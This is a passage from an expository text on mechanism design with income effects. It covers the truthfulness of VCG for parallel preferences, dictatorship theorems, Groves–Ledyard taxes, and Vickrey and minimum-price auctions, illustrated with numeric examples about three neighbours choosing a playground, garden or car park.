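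The last term is the same for every outcome, so she ranks these gaps in the same order as the organiser ranks the totals. This holds for every agent with a positive weight, so $a^*$ is a favourite of all of them. If an agent has zero weight, her report affects neither the outcome nor her payment. Honesty is therefore a best choice for everyone. Standard prices also make the mechanism individually rational with no subsidy.

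The proof does not use the size of the utilities. Stretching the upper half of Ruth's table so that a free playground gave her 800 units instead of 80 would not change the mechanism, as long as the curves remained sideways shifts of one another. This is an advantage over charges that correct for the utility each agent loses by paying, where the organiser must know how that loss curves as the payment grows. Here the curvature of Ruth's utility can stay private because it depends on how well off she is.

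### Roberts' theorem with willingness to pay

Roberts proved that weighted VCG mechanisms are the only truthful ones for quasi-linear agents with unrestricted values and at least three outcomes. Ma and colleagues prove the counterpart for parallel types, also with at least three outcomes. Their theorem covers truthful, deterministic, individually rational mechanisms that can select every outcome and give no subsidy. Willingness to pay must be *unrestricted*, meaning that for any list of non-negative numbers with at least one zero, each agent has some possible type whose willingness to pay matches the list. Every such mechanism then chooses an outcome that maximizes $c_a + \sum_i w_i m_i(a)$ for fixed bonuses $c_a$ and non-negative weights $w_i$, not all zero.

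Individual rationality and no subsidy are added conditions that Roberts did not use. Together they force every price list to be standard. If all the prices were above zero, an agent whose willingness to pay was below every price would end up worse off than at her fallback. If some price were negative, an agent who liked that outcome best would end up better off than with her favourite for free, which can happen only if the mechanism pays her. The parallel condition restricts preferences only in the range that standard prices reach. Individual rationality and no subsidy also remove the freedom that quasi-linear utility leaves in the term $h_i$, because with a positive weight and standard prices the charges must be those of the weighted Clarke rule.

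The proof begins with one agent changing her report while the others hold still. Suppose that the winner was $a$ when her willingness to pay was $m$, and is $b$ when it is $m'$. At the same prices, $a$ was her favourite before and $b$ is now, so

$$m(a) - p(a) \ge m(b) - p(b) \quad\text{and}\quad m'(b) - p(b) \ge m'(a) - p(a).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the prices and leaves $m'(b) - m(b) \ge m'(a) - m(a)$. For the winning outcome to change from $a$ to $b$, the agent's willingness to pay for $b$ must have risen at least as much as her willingness to pay for $a$. Economists call this weak monotonicity. Applying it to one agent after another shows that if $a$ wins, and then everyone's willingness to pay rises more for $a$ than for any other outcome, $a$ still wins.

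From there Ma and colleagues follow a proof by Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*. For each pair of outcomes $a$ and $b$, they collect the lists of gaps $m_i(a) - m_i(b)$, one gap per agent, at which $a$ can win. If $a$ can win over $b$ at one list and $b$ over $c$ at another, then $a$ can win over $c$ at any list slightly above their sum. This step needs a third outcome. After a shift by a constant for each pair, the collections are the same except at their edges, and each fills one side of a flat boundary. The tilt of the boundary gives the weights, and the shifts give the bonuses.

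Lavi and colleagues let values be any real numbers, whereas willingness to pay cannot be negative and must be zero for some outcome. But their argument uses only differences between outcomes, which can still be any real numbers. When a step produces a list whose smallest entry isn't zero, Ma and colleagues subtract that entry from every entry in the list.

### Nehama's reply

Nehama thinks that the theorem carries over so easily because parallel agents were almost quasi-linear to begin with. His case is easy to check from the definition. Let $a$ be the outcome that an agent likes best when everything is free. The parallel condition gives her utility from any other outcome $b$ at payment $z$ as her utility from $a$ at $z + m_i(a) - m_i(b)$. Since $m_i(a)$ is fixed, this depends only on the difference $m_i(b) - z$, and so

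$$u_i(b,z) = \varphi\big(m_i(b) - z\big)$$

for some increasing function $\varphi$, as long as $z$ lies between 0 and $m_i(b)$. An increasing function never changes a ranking. Within that range, she chooses exactly as a quasi-linear agent with values $m_i(b)$ would.

Ruth's $\varphi$ in the first table doubles any surplus up to 20 dollars and adds 20 to any larger surplus. Without $\varphi$, her utilities are $60 - z$ for the playground and $20 - z$ for the garden. An observer could not tell which description is right from her choices between outcomes at stated prices in this range.

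Nehama seems to be right about this, and Ma and colleagues hardly dispute it. They note that an agent with a parallel type chooses between two outcomes based only on the difference in their prices, within the range of interest. They also describe parallel preferences as allowing a kind of wealth effect, since Ruth minds a dollar less when she has the playground than when she has the garden. That is true of her utility numbers, but it never changes what she picks, so it is not the kind of income effect that causes trouble for VCG.

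The bend in Ruth's utility could matter if the mechanism used chance. Suppose she judges a lottery by its average utility, using these same utility numbers. A coin toss between a free playground and a free car park is then worth 40 to her, the same as a certain playground at 40 dollars. Her quasi-linear double would pay only 30 dollars to have the playground for certain instead of the coin toss, even though the two agree about every certain outcome in the range. Nehama leaves open the general problem of mechanisms that use chance. But if the organiser just picks one of several truthful mechanisms at random, honesty is still a best choice for both Ruth and her double, whichever one is picked.

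### What the parallel condition leaves free

A parallel type can differ from a quasi-linear one only outside the range, where the condition requires nothing beyond the basic assumptions about utility. One region outside the range consists of outcomes the agent likes less than the fallback. Suppose Ruth the borrower has 60 dollars in cash instead of 10, with values of 60, 20 and 0 as before. She still repays double on any loan, but she would have to borrow only at prices above 60 dollars, and she would turn down every option at those prices anyway. Her preferences are therefore parallel, and VCG is truthful for her. With 50 dollars in cash, her preferences are not parallel. She would pay 40 dollars more for the playground than for a free garden, but only 35 more if the garden cost 20, because she would have to borrow the last 5 dollars. A shortage of cash is therefore no problem if it affects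 only prices above the most the agent would willingly pay.

When a decision has only two options, every type is parallel. The worse option has a willingness to pay of zero, so the condition applies to it at a single payment, where it holds by definition. If the neighbours had to choose only between a playground and a car park, even the Ruth with 10 dollars could safely report the 35 dollars she would pay for the playground. If the playground is free and the car park is not, she prefers the playground. If the car park is free, she only has to compare the playground's price with 35 dollars.

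The condition also does not restrict an agent's preferences over receiving money. Someone who would lose part of her welfare benefits if the organiser paid her may have odd preferences at negative payments, but under standard prices she is never paid. Nehama's positive representation, by contrast, requires quasi-linear preferences wherever utility is above the threshold, including at negative payments. His formal class therefore excludes some parallel types, although he describes parallel preferences as a special case of the general idea.

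The parallel domain does not contain Nehama's class either. In one of his examples, an agent gets utilities of −1, −2 and −3 from outcomes a, b and c when all are free. If she receives 3 units of money whichever outcome wins, the utilities become 0, 1 and 2, so the money reverses her ranking. She is quasi-linear only while her utility is at least zero, and she can reach zero only by being paid. Her fallback is c for free, and compared with that she would pay up to 6 for a and up to 1 for b, a difference of 5. But if she could have b for free, she would pay only up to 3 for a, so she is not parallel.

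A variant of Ma and colleagues' mechanism can accommodate Nehama's agent. The organiser picks a fixed payment $z^*$, measures willingness to pay from each agent's worst outcome at that payment instead of at zero, and adds $z^*$ to every charge. The variant is truthful if preferences are parallel from that starting point. With $z^* = -3$, Nehama's agent gets 3 units in advance and behaves as if a, b and c were worth 0, 1 and 2 to her. The mechanism remains individually rational because agents receive the fixed payment, but it no longer guarantees no subsidy, since the organiser may have to pay them. With a positive $z^*$, nobody receives money, but an honest agent may end up worse off than at her original fallback.

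Parallel preferences allow this freedom only outside the range that prices normally reach. Within that range, they exclude any agent who finds the next dollar harder to give up because of what she has already paid, as many people with tight budgets do. In their first paper, Ma and colleagues expected most realistic applications to involve utilities outside the parallel domain.

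## Why other preferences leave only dictatorship

VCG with willingness to pay in place of value can fail for an agent whose preferences are not parallel. Ma and colleagues looked for other mechanisms in their first paper and found that only a dictatorship met their conditions, just as in voting without money. They considered two agents and at least three outcomes, and allowed any utility that falls continuously as the payment rises. The mechanism had to be truthful and deterministic, never pay the agents, and be *unanimous*, which means that if both agents like the same outcome best when everything is free, that outcome wins and nobody pays.

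That theorem lets agents have widely varied preferences, but their later paper shows that ruling out the stranger ones helps very little. Its theorems concern *fixed-price dictatorship*, in which the organiser names one agent as dictator and sets a price for each outcome before anyone reports. The dictator gets her favourite outcome at those prices and pays for it. Suppose Ruth is the dictator, and the playground costs her 40 dollars, the garden 10 and the car park nothing. She faced the same prices in the neighbours' vote, but now nothing Omar or Ines reports can change them.

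This mechanism is truthful for any preferences. If no price is negative and at least one is zero, it is also individually rational with no subsidy. Omar and Ines can be charged only when Ruth has two equally good favourites and the organiser lets them settle the tie. Ma and colleagues add that if any agent may leave and accept, at no charge, whatever the others would choose without her, the dictator must get everything free. Otherwise Ruth would sometimes leave and get the playground for nothing.

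### One non-parallel type is enough

The main theorem covers mechanisms with the VCG properties: truthful, deterministic, individually rational, without subsidy and able to select every outcome. With at least three outcomes, every such mechanism is a fixed-price dictatorship if two conditions hold:

- Each agent's possible types include a set of parallel types with unrestricted willingness to pay. The set of all quasi-linear types is one example.
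- For all agents but at most one, the possible types also include at least one that is not parallel.

Only dictatorship remains even if no agent actually has the non-parallel type, because the organiser cannot rule it out. If she knew that two agents were parallel, she could run the weighted VCG mechanism on their reports alone, and neither would be a dictator.

An example with two neighbours shows why the theorem holds. Ines has moved away, and Omar and Ruth may each have any quasi-linear type. Ruth may also have one other type, the non-parallel one from earlier. With that type, her utility at a payment of $z$ is $60 - z$ from the playground, $50 - 2.5z$ from the garden and $-z$ from the car park.

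Suppose that a mechanism with the VCG properties gives weight to both neighbours. When both report quasi-linear types, the extended Roberts' theorem says that it maximizes a weighted total of their willingness to pay. Let both weights be 1, with no bonuses. (Other positive weights change the figures but not the argument.) Omar's report then determines Ruth's price list, and she faces the same list if she reports the odd type, because her own report cannot affect it. Here are her prices and utilities for two reports that Omar might send:

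| | Playground | Garden | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Omar would pay** | 45 | 60 | 0 |
| Ruth's price | 15 | 0 | 60 |
| Ruth's utility | 45 | 50 | −60 |
| **Omar would pay** | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Ruth's price | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Ruth's utility | 30 | 25 | 0 |

In the top half, Ruth wants the garden, so the garden must win and Omar must want it too. He would pay 15 dollars more for it than for the playground, so his price list can make it at most 15 dollars more expensive. In the bottom half, Ruth wants the playground. Omar would pay 20 dollars more for the garden, so he will agree to the playground only if the garden costs him at least 20 dollars more. But Omar's price list depends only on Ruth's report, which is the same in both halves. No list can meet both requirements, so one of the neighbours must have a weight of zero.

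The other neighbour is then a dictator whenever both types are quasi-linear, with prices that depend only on the organiser's bonuses. Ma and colleagues extend this to the odd types by adding them one agent at a time. Suppose Omar is the dictator and likes the playground best at his fixed prices. Ruth must be unable to get anything else at any price, because otherwise a quasi-linear Ruth who valued it enough would buy it. Her price list does not depend on her report, so an odd Ruth can also get only the playground. Her odd report cannot change Omar's prices either. If it made the playground more expensive for him relative to the garden, some Omar would want the playground at the old prices and the garden at the new ones, while Ruth could still get only the playground.

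A variant of the theorem requires Pareto efficiency instead of the ability to select every outcome. Ma and colleagues conclude that only a dictatorship with no charges then remains if even one agent has one non-parallel type, however many agents there are. Their definition of efficiency seems to exclude even that dictatorship. Under this definition, a result is inefficient if a different outcome and payments could make someone better off and nobody worse off without reducing the organiser's revenue. If Omar would pay 100 dollars for the garden and Ruth, the dictator, prefers the playground by only 1 dollar, he could pay her 2 dollars to choose the garden, and both would gain.

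### Fees that avoid the problem, and why they fail with two slopes

The main theorem depends on individual rationality and no subsidy. Suppose Ruth's odd type is $60 - z$ for the playground and $-z$ for the car park, as before, but her utility from the garden is 30 when it is free, falls by 2 for each of the first 10 dollars she pays, and falls by 1 for each dollar after that. Each dollar she receives adds 1 to her utility, whatever the outcome. Her utility is quasi-linear except over the first 10 dollars she pays. The organiser can again use a fixed payment $z^*$, here 10 dollars, and run VCG as if Ruth's values were 60, 20 and 0. Every price Ruth faces is then at least 10 dollars, but she may have to pay 10 dollars for the car park. Giving her 30 dollars in advance and using values of 60, 30 and 0 would also work, but would require a subsidy.

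Such fixes depend on a range of payments in which the odd type behaves normally. Ma and colleagues rule them out by using a domain with no such range. Each agent's utility from an outcome is linear in her payment, with one of two slopes. The values at zero payment can be any numbers, and the two slopes can occur in any combination. With at least three outcomes, every truthful, deterministic mechanism that can select each of them is a fixed-price dictatorship, even if it is allowed to pay agents or leave them worse off than at their fallback.

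To see why, suppose again that Ruth and Omar both have positive weights. If Omar changes his report but not how much more he would pay for the playground than for the garden, the gap between Ruth's prices for those two outcomes stays the same. If both of her prices rose by 10 dollars, she might switch from the playground to the garden, because the extra payment could bother her more with the playground. But Omar's prices and the extra amount he would pay for the playground have not changed, so he can accept the switch only if he is indifferent between the two, and a tiny change in Ruth's values would break that tie.

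Her price for the playground can therefore depend on Omar's report only through how much more he would pay for it than for the garden. By the same reasoning, it can depend only on how much more he would pay for it than for the car park. He can change either amount while keeping the other fixed, so her price for the playground cannot depend on his report at all. The same is true of her price for the garden. But if Omar has any weight, the gap between the two prices must depend on his report, which is a contradiction.

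The slopes can be as close as 1 and 1.01, and the theorem holds even if the organiser knows both numbers.

### Fewer outcomes, or a random ballot

With only two outcomes, every type is parallel, so the organiser could avoid dictatorship by removing all but two outcomes from the ballot. The theorems exclude this by requiring that every outcome can win. Removing outcomes might also eliminate the best one, and it gives whoever draws up the ballot a good deal of power.

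Chance can draw up the ballot instead. Suppose Ines is back, and she and Omar are quasi-linear, with the same willingness to pay as before: 0, 50 and 30 dollars for Omar and 20, 0 and 30 for Ines. The organiser draws two of the three options at random, asks each neighbour how much more she or he would pay for the better one when the other is free, and runs VCG on that pair:

| Options drawn | Bids for the first option | Bids for the second option | Winner | Charges |
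|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground, garden | Ruth 10, Ines 20 | Omar 50 | Garden | Omar 30 |
| Playground, car park | Ruth 60 | Omar 30, Ines 10 | Playground | Ruth 40 |
| Garden, car park | Ruth 20, Omar 20 | Ines 30 | Garden | Ruth 10, Omar 10 |

Honesty is a best choice after every draw, even for agents whose preferences are far from parallel. Every option can win, nobody is a dictator, and the mechanism is individually rational with no subsidy. The theorems therefore need the assumption that the mechanism is deterministic. But because the ballot is drawn at random, good options are often left off it. The best option is absent a third of the time when there are three options, and four times out of five when there are ten.

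### Preferences whose form the organiser knows

In the two-slopes domain, knowing the two slopes does not help the organiser unless she also knows which slope goes with which outcome. Suppose she knows that each dollar Ruth pays lowers her utility by 2.5 if the garden wins and by 1 otherwise. She can then ask for Ruth's utilities at zero payment, which are 60 for the playground, 50 for the garden and 0 for the car park, and treat each unit of utility as a dollar. Adding Omar's and Ines's figures gives totals of 80, 100 and 60, so the garden wins. Ruth's VCG payment is 10 units, so the organiser charges her 4 dollars, which lowers her utility by 10.

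This is the correction that worked for Ruth the borrower, applied separately to each outcome. It does not contradict the theorems, because it works only if all of Ruth's possible types have the same slopes. Reiter (1996), in *Relative Preferences and Public Goods*, finds a similar exception for people who care how their income compares with other people's. A tax on Omar then affects Ruth's utility even if she pays nothing. Reiter shows that Groves mechanisms remain optimal if the taxes are suitably transformed, as long as it is public knowledge how strongly people care about these comparisons. For cases where this is private, he proposes versions of Clarke's mechanism that balance the budget.

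### Outcomes that do not concern everyone

The neighbours' price lists fail because all three people must choose the same option. Buyers in a shop do not have this problem, because one can leave with a chair and another with a lamp. Like Roberts' theorem, the dictatorship theorems do not apply to assignments of objects, because an agent usually does not care what the others get.

Impossibility results also arise with private goods. Malik and Mishra (2020) study auctions of bundles in which each buyer divides the bundles into acceptable and unacceptable ones and is indifferent within each group at equal payments. If buyers may have any preferences of this kind, no mechanism is truthful, Pareto efficient, individually rational and free of subsidies. A generalized VCG mechanism has all four properties if income effects are positive, meaning that a buyer will pay more for an acceptable bundle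 when she is richer. VCG also works if all buyers are quasi-linear and have such two-group preferences, but allowing even one type that does not fit the two-group pattern (and meets some natural conditions) brings back the impossibility.

### Efficient public goods in Nash equilibrium

The last premise is that honesty must be best whatever the others report. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions*, proved that even with quasi-linear utility, a truthful mechanism for a broad class of problems misses full Pareto optimality in virtually every case. VCG falls short because the organiser cannot freely return the money it collects.

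Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended this kind of result to economies in which people cannot be split into groups with no possible conflict of interest between them. In these economies, every continuous truthful mechanism gives non-optimal results for an open dense set of preference profiles. This means that arbitrarily close to any profile there is one where the result is non-optimal, and it stays non-optimal under any sufficiently small change to that profile. The theorem covers both economies with public goods and ordinary exchange economies, where people only trade what they already own.

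Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, gave up truthfulness in this strong sense and settled for *Nash equilibrium*, in which each person's message is best for her given the messages that the others actually send. Their mechanism decides how much of a public good to buy, and it allows income effects. With one public good, each of $n \ge 3$ people sends a single number $m_i$, the amount she wants to add to what the others request. It can be negative. The government buys the sum $y = \sum_j m_j$ at a price of $q$ per unit and charges person $i$ a tax of

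$$T_i = \alpha_i q y + \frac{\gamma}{2}\left[\frac{n-1}{n}(m_i - \mu_i)^2 - \sigma_i^2\right].$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is her share of the cost, and the shares add up to 1. The number $\gamma$ is positive and fixed in advance, and $\mu_i$ is the average of the other people's requests. The term $\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{j \neq i}(m_j - \mu_i)^2$ measures how much those requests differ. She pays her share of the cost plus a penalty for departing from the others' average, and gets a rebate that she cannot influence. Across the whole group, the penalties and rebates cancel, so the taxes exactly pay for the public good.

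If she raises her request slightly, her tax rises at a rate of $\alpha_i q + \gamma(m_i - \bar m)$ per unit, where $\bar m$ is the average request. In equilibrium, this rate equals the most she would pay per unit for a little more of the good. When we add everyone's rates, the differences from the average cancel and the sum is $q$. The group's combined willingness to pay for one more unit therefore equals its price, which is the usual condition for an efficient amount of a public good. This argument holds even if her willingness to pay depends on how much money she has left.

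Suppose the neighbours are buying trees at 30 dollars each, and each person's utility is the money she or he has left multiplied by the number of trees. Someone who has just paid a large tax will then pay less for another tree. With equal cost shares and $\gamma = 2$, the following is an equilibrium:

| | Ruth | Omar | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money before tax | 292 | 232 | 196 |
| Trees requested | 6 | 4 | 2 |
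| Tax | 124 | 112 | 124 |
| Money left | 168 | 120 | 72 |
| Willingness to pay at the margin, per tree | 14 | 10 | 6 |

They buy 12 trees for 360 dollars, and the taxes raise exactly that. The last row adds up to 30, the price of a tree. Ruth's utility would fall from 2,016 to about 1,995 if she asked for 5 trees instead of 6, and to about 1,993 if she asked for 7.

Ruth's request is honest in the narrow sense that it reveals her true marginal willingness to pay, 14 dollars, at the amount the government ends up buying. Groves and Ledyard show that this is true of every person's best message. But Ruth cannot work out her best message from her own preferences alone. If Omar asked for 7 trees instead of 4, her best request would be about 5.4. Each person needs to know the average and the spread of the others' requests.

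Groves and Ledyard analyze only the mechanism's equilibrium, not how people reach it, so they do not suggest that it could be put to work directly. They cite Vernon Smith's experiments with a simpler version, in which small groups adjusted their messages step by step and quickly arrived at the optimum. *Are Groves–Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?* (1983) gives an example that suggests there may be difficulties with large groups, even though an efficient equilibrium exists.

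A sophisticated person can still gain by acting strategically, working out how the others will respond to her message instead of taking their messages as given. There may also be no equilibrium. Suppose everyone but one person has the same tastes and wants to spend nearly all their income on the public good. The remaining person gets no rebate, because the others' requests are identical, and the tax may bankrupt her. Groves and Ledyard rule this out by assuming, for example, that people stop wanting more of the public good once there is a great deal of it. They returned to the problem in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods* (Groves and Ledyard, 1980). According to *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes*, VCG can also bankrupt people when it is used for public goods, and coalitions can manipulate it even when there are no income effects.

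A smaller departure from dominant strategies is to tolerate lies that gain very little. Schummer (1999), in *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation*, objects that Nash equilibrium assumes a great deal about what players know, and proposes a compromise that assumes people won't bother to manipulate when they have little to gain. This makes the two-slopes theorem much less of an obstacle when the slopes are close. Suppose each dollar lowers Ruth's utility by either 1 or 1.01 units, depending on the outcome, and the organiser runs ordinary VCG on her utilities at zero payment. Treating both slopes as 1 understates the utility she loses to a bill by at most 1 percent. If her bill is 40 dollars when she reports honestly, no lie can gain her more than 0.4 units of utility, or about 40 cents.

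## Selling objects to buyers with income effects

The dictatorship theorems do not apply to sales of objects, because buyers can choose different things. The seller only has to avoid promising the same object to two buyers.

### One object

Suppose Ruth and Omar both want a painting, and each would have to borrow part of the price, repaying 2 dollars for every dollar borrowed. Ruth has 20 dollars in cash and values the painting at 100 dollars. At a price of 60, she would spend her cash, borrow 40 and repay 80, for a total of 100, so her willingness to pay is 60. Omar has 30 dollars in cash and values the painting at 70, so his willingness to pay is 50.

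The seller asks for these two numbers and runs Vickrey's second-price auction on them. Ruth wins the painting and pays Omar's number, 50 dollars. With the loan, this costs her 80 dollars and leaves her 20 dollars better off. If the seller had instead asked what the painting was worth to each of them and charged Ruth Omar's answer of 70 dollars, it would have cost her 120 dollars with the loan.

Neither buyer can gain by lying. Ruth's bid decides whether she buys but not what she pays, because Omar's bid sets her price, and she is glad to buy at 50. Omar could win only at a price of 60, which would cost him 90 dollars for a painting worth 70. Each buyer can only win or lose, and with two options every type is parallel, so the seller doesn't need to know how much cash the buyers have or what interest they pay.

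The result is also Pareto efficient, counting the seller's revenue. Omar would give Ruth at most 50 dollars for the painting, which would only return what she paid and put her back at her fallback, leaving her worse off than she is now. The argument works for any kind of income effect, because the winner has paid as much as any loser would offer.

Ruth would want 70 dollars for the painting, assuming she could cancel the loan before any interest fell due. She would then have no painting and a profit of 20 dollars, which is as good as her present position. Buying cheaply has left her better off, and the positive income effect raises her asking price above the 60 dollars she was willing to pay.

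The same auction works for several identical objects, such as operating licences, if each buyer wants only one. With three licences, the three highest bidders win and each pays the fourth-highest bid. In *Vickrey allocation rule with income effect*, Saitoh and Serizawa (2008) proved that when the possible preferences include income effects, no other mechanism is truthful, efficient and individually rational without subsidy.

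### A cutoff and its price

In the auction, Ruth wins if her willingness to pay exceeds Omar's bid of 50, and she then pays 50. In *Mechanism design without quasilinearity*, Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2020) prove general results that explain why the cutoff for winning must equal the price.

They hold the other agents' reports fixed and look at the possible types of one agent. Write $V_R(a, z)$ for the payment at which type $R$ finds outcome $a$ exactly as good as $z$, where $z$ is some pair of outcome and payment. Suppose type $R$ gets outcome $a$ and type $R'$ gets the pair $z$. The mechanism is *monotone* if, for all such types,

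$$V_R(a,z) \ge V_{R'}(a,z).$$

Monotonicity means that the type that gets $a$ must be willing to pay at least as much for it as the type that doesn't, when both start from what the second type gets. Kazumura and colleagues show that if the possible types are varied enough, a mechanism is truthful exactly when it is monotone and has one price for each outcome. The types are varied enough if, for example, they include all small departures from quasi-linear utility with positive income effects.

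For the painting, the inequality amounts to two conditions. Types that win must be willing to pay at least as much for it as types that lose. And if every type had bought it at the sale price, the winning types would have to ask at least as much as the losing types to give it up.

Now suppose the seller keeps the cutoff at 50 but lowers the price to 45. The mechanism is no longer truthful, because a buyer willing to pay 49 loses and would gain by exaggerating. If all types are quasi-linear, it is still monotone, because a quasi-linear buyer's asking price equals her willingness to pay. It can violate monotonicity only when there are income effects. For example, one type might be willing to pay 49 but, having bought at 45, ask 52 to give the painting up. Another might be willing to pay 51 and ask 51.50. The first loses and the second wins, although the first asks more. This cannot happen at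 a price of 50, because anyone willing to pay more than 50 would also ask more than 50 to give the painting up, and anyone willing to pay less would accept less.

The second general result is that each rule for choosing outcomes has at most one payment rule that makes it truthful. With quasi-linear utility, the seller could charge Ruth 10 dollars more whether she won or lost, and she would still be honest. Suppose the seller tries this when some buyers may have income effects, keeping the cutoff at 50 dollars. A buyer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between winning and losing. If losing costs 10 dollars, a quasi-linear buyer at the cutoff is indifferent when winning costs 60. A borrower who has 20 dollars in cash and values the painting at 80 is also at the cutoff, but she is indifferent when winning costs 55. No single price for winning makes both buyers indifferent, so the seller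 can't charge buyers who lose.

An entry fee is still possible if the seller fixes it in advance and ranks buyers by what they would pay after the fee, but this may change who wins. The fee must not depend on other people's reports, as it may in VCG. Morimoto and Serizawa (2015), in *Strategy-proofness and efficiency with non-quasi-linear preferences*, give an example in which one buyer's fee equals the other's reported willingness to pay. In dollars, suppose Ruth would pay 40 for an object and reports this honestly. Omar's fee is then 40, after which he would pay only 20 for the object, so Ruth wins at a price of 20. If she reports 70 instead, Omar's higher fee leaves him willing to pay only 10, and she gains because her price falls to 10.

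These results also make it simpler to maximize revenue from a single buyer. Kazumura and colleagues show that, among truthful and individually rational mechanisms that don't use randomness, the best one charges nothing for losing and a fixed price for winning. The seller therefore only needs to know how the buyer's willingness to pay is distributed. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 dollars, the best price is 50 dollars, whatever income effects the buyer has.

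### Several objects, one to each buyer

When the objects differ, willingness to pay from zero is no longer enough. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ines each want one market stall and two are for sale. Stall B is ready to use, but stall A needs fitting out. Every dollar Ruth pays for A is a dollar she cannot spend on equipment, so it costs her 2 dollars' worth of benefit. Her utility at a payment of $z$ is $180 - 2z$ with A and $100 - z$ with B. The following amounts, in dollars, are ten times those in an example by Morimoto and Serizawa:

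| Willingness to pay | Stall A | Stall B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90 | 100 |
| Omar | 30 | 50 |
| Ines | 60 | 20 |

With these numbers, VCG gives B to Ruth for 50 dollars and A to Ines for 40. But Ruth could get A for 60 by reporting 80 for A and 50 for B, which would give her a utility of 60 instead of 50. The outcome under honest reporting is also inefficient. If Omar and Ines are quasi-linear, the seller could give A to Ruth for 60 and B to Omar for 50, and pay Ines 20 for losing her stall. Revenue would still be 90 dollars, Omar and Ines would be as well off as before, and Ruth would be better off.

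Demange and Gale (1985), in *The Strategy Structure of Two-Sided Matching Markets*, analysed a different mechanism, in which each object has one price for everybody. Prices are in *equilibrium* if every unsold object has a price of zero and the seller can give every buyer a favourite option at those prices, which may be to buy nothing. There can be many equilibria, such as every price from 50 to 60 in the sale of the painting. The mechanism selects the *minimum-price equilibrium*, which always exists and in which every object has its lowest equilibrium price.

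We can find it for the two stalls by starting at zero and raising the price of whatever too many people want:

| Price of A | Price of B | Ruth wants | Omar wants | Ines wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 40 | 0 | A or B | B | A or B |
| 50 | 20 | A or B | B | A |
| 60 | 40 | A or B | B | A or nothing |

At first Ruth and Ines both want A, so only A's price rises. Once it reaches 40 dollars, three people are competing for two stalls, and both prices have to rise. B's price rises twice as fast because Ruth minds each dollar twice as much when she pays it for A, and at any other rate she would come to prefer one stall. When A costs 60 dollars and B costs 40, Ines is willing to leave with nothing, Ruth takes A, and Omar takes B.

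No equilibrium has a lower price for either stall. If A cost less than 60 and B at least 40, Ruth and Ines would both want only A. If B cost less than 40 and A at least 60, Ruth and Omar would both want only B. If A cost less than 60 and B less than 40, all three buyers would want a stall. This argument uses only Omar's and Ines's willingness to pay from zero, so the prices would be the same if they had income effects too.

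Ruth's preferences at positive prices determine whether Ines or Omar gets the other stall. If her utility were quasi-linear with the same willingness to pay, the lowest equilibrium prices would be 40 for A and 50 for B. She would take B, Ines would take A and Omar would get nothing, just as under VCG.

Many governments sell radio spectrum in auctions where the prices of all licences rise together. Morimoto and Serizawa prove that an idealised version, with prices that rise continuously and bidders who state their demands honestly, always stops at the minimum-price equilibrium. They add that licence prices often equal or exceed a bidder's annual revenue, which makes income effects hard to ignore.

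### Why the lowest prices keep buyers honest

Ruth's report can affect the equilibrium prices, so it is not obvious that she should tell the truth. The proof that she should relies on a property of the lowest equilibrium prices that Morimoto and Serizawa establish for buyers with income effects. In any group of objects with positive prices, the objects must be outnumbered by the buyers who count at least one of them among their favourites. Otherwise there would be too little competition to hold the prices up, and an equilibrium with lower prices would exist.

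Suppose Ruth could gain by lying, say by getting B for less than 40 dollars. B was already Omar's favourite at 40, so at the new prices he must end up with something even better. Ruth has B, so he must be getting A for less than 60. Ines was indifferent between A at 60 and nothing, so now that A is cheaper, she must get a stall too. This is impossible, because there are three buyers and only two stalls. With more objects the chain is longer, but it always ends with more buyers than objects. The same argument shows that no group of buyers can all gain by lying together.

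Higher equilibrium prices do not have this property. The highest equilibrium price for the painting is 60 dollars, which is Ruth's own bid, so she would do better to bid 51.

### The only mechanism with these properties

Demange and Gale's mechanism is truthful, efficient and individually rational, and it never pays anyone. Morimoto and Serizawa prove that it is the only such mechanism, apart from ties, if there are more buyers than objects and each buyer can receive at most one. Buyers may have any preferences that are continuous in money, as long as they like objects, dislike payments, and can be compensated for any change of object with some amount of money. The theorem doesn't require the full no-subsidy condition, that no buyer is ever paid, but only that losers are never paid. Sakai and Serizawa (2021) extend the result to any number of buyers and objects, using the full condition.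 Wakabayashi, Sakai and Serizawa (2025), in *A general characterization of the minimum price Walrasian rule with reserve prices*, study the version in which the seller sets a lowest acceptable price.

A public seller may care more about fairness than about efficiency. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2026) therefore replaces efficiency with two simpler conditions. Buyers with identical preferences must end up equally well off, and the seller must sell every object. With at least two different objects and more buyers than objects, the minimum-price mechanism is again the only truthful and individually rational mechanism without subsidy that meets these conditions. It is also efficient, even though efficiency was not required. If the seller instead let one buyer take any object for free and sold the rest at minimum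 prices, the mechanism would still be truthful, but another buyer with the same preferences could end up worse off. Such unequal treatment has led to lawsuits against auctioneers in the United States, while inefficiency usually has no legal consequences.

Income effects make this uniqueness result possible. If the seller knows that every buyer has quasi-linear utility, or that all income effects are positive, other mechanisms also meet the five conditions. The more types she has to allow for, the more misreports a truthful mechanism has to deter, so fewer mechanisms meet the conditions.

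A stronger idea of fairness conflicts with efficiency even when the objects are identical. In *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems*, Kurashita and Sakai (2026) require that there be one package, a payment with or without an object, that every buyer finds exactly as good as what she gets. Suppose Ines joins the auction for the painting and would pay at most 30 dollars, and she and Omar both lose. Omar finds losing as good as getting the painting for 50 dollars, while Ines finds it as good as getting the painting for 30, so the common package cannot include the painting. The package also cannot be no painting and no payment, because Ruth is better off than that. Kurashita and Sakai prove that no truthful, individually rational mechanism without subsidy can be both efficient and fair in this sense if the number of objects is less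 than the number of buyers minus one.

### Buyers who want several objects

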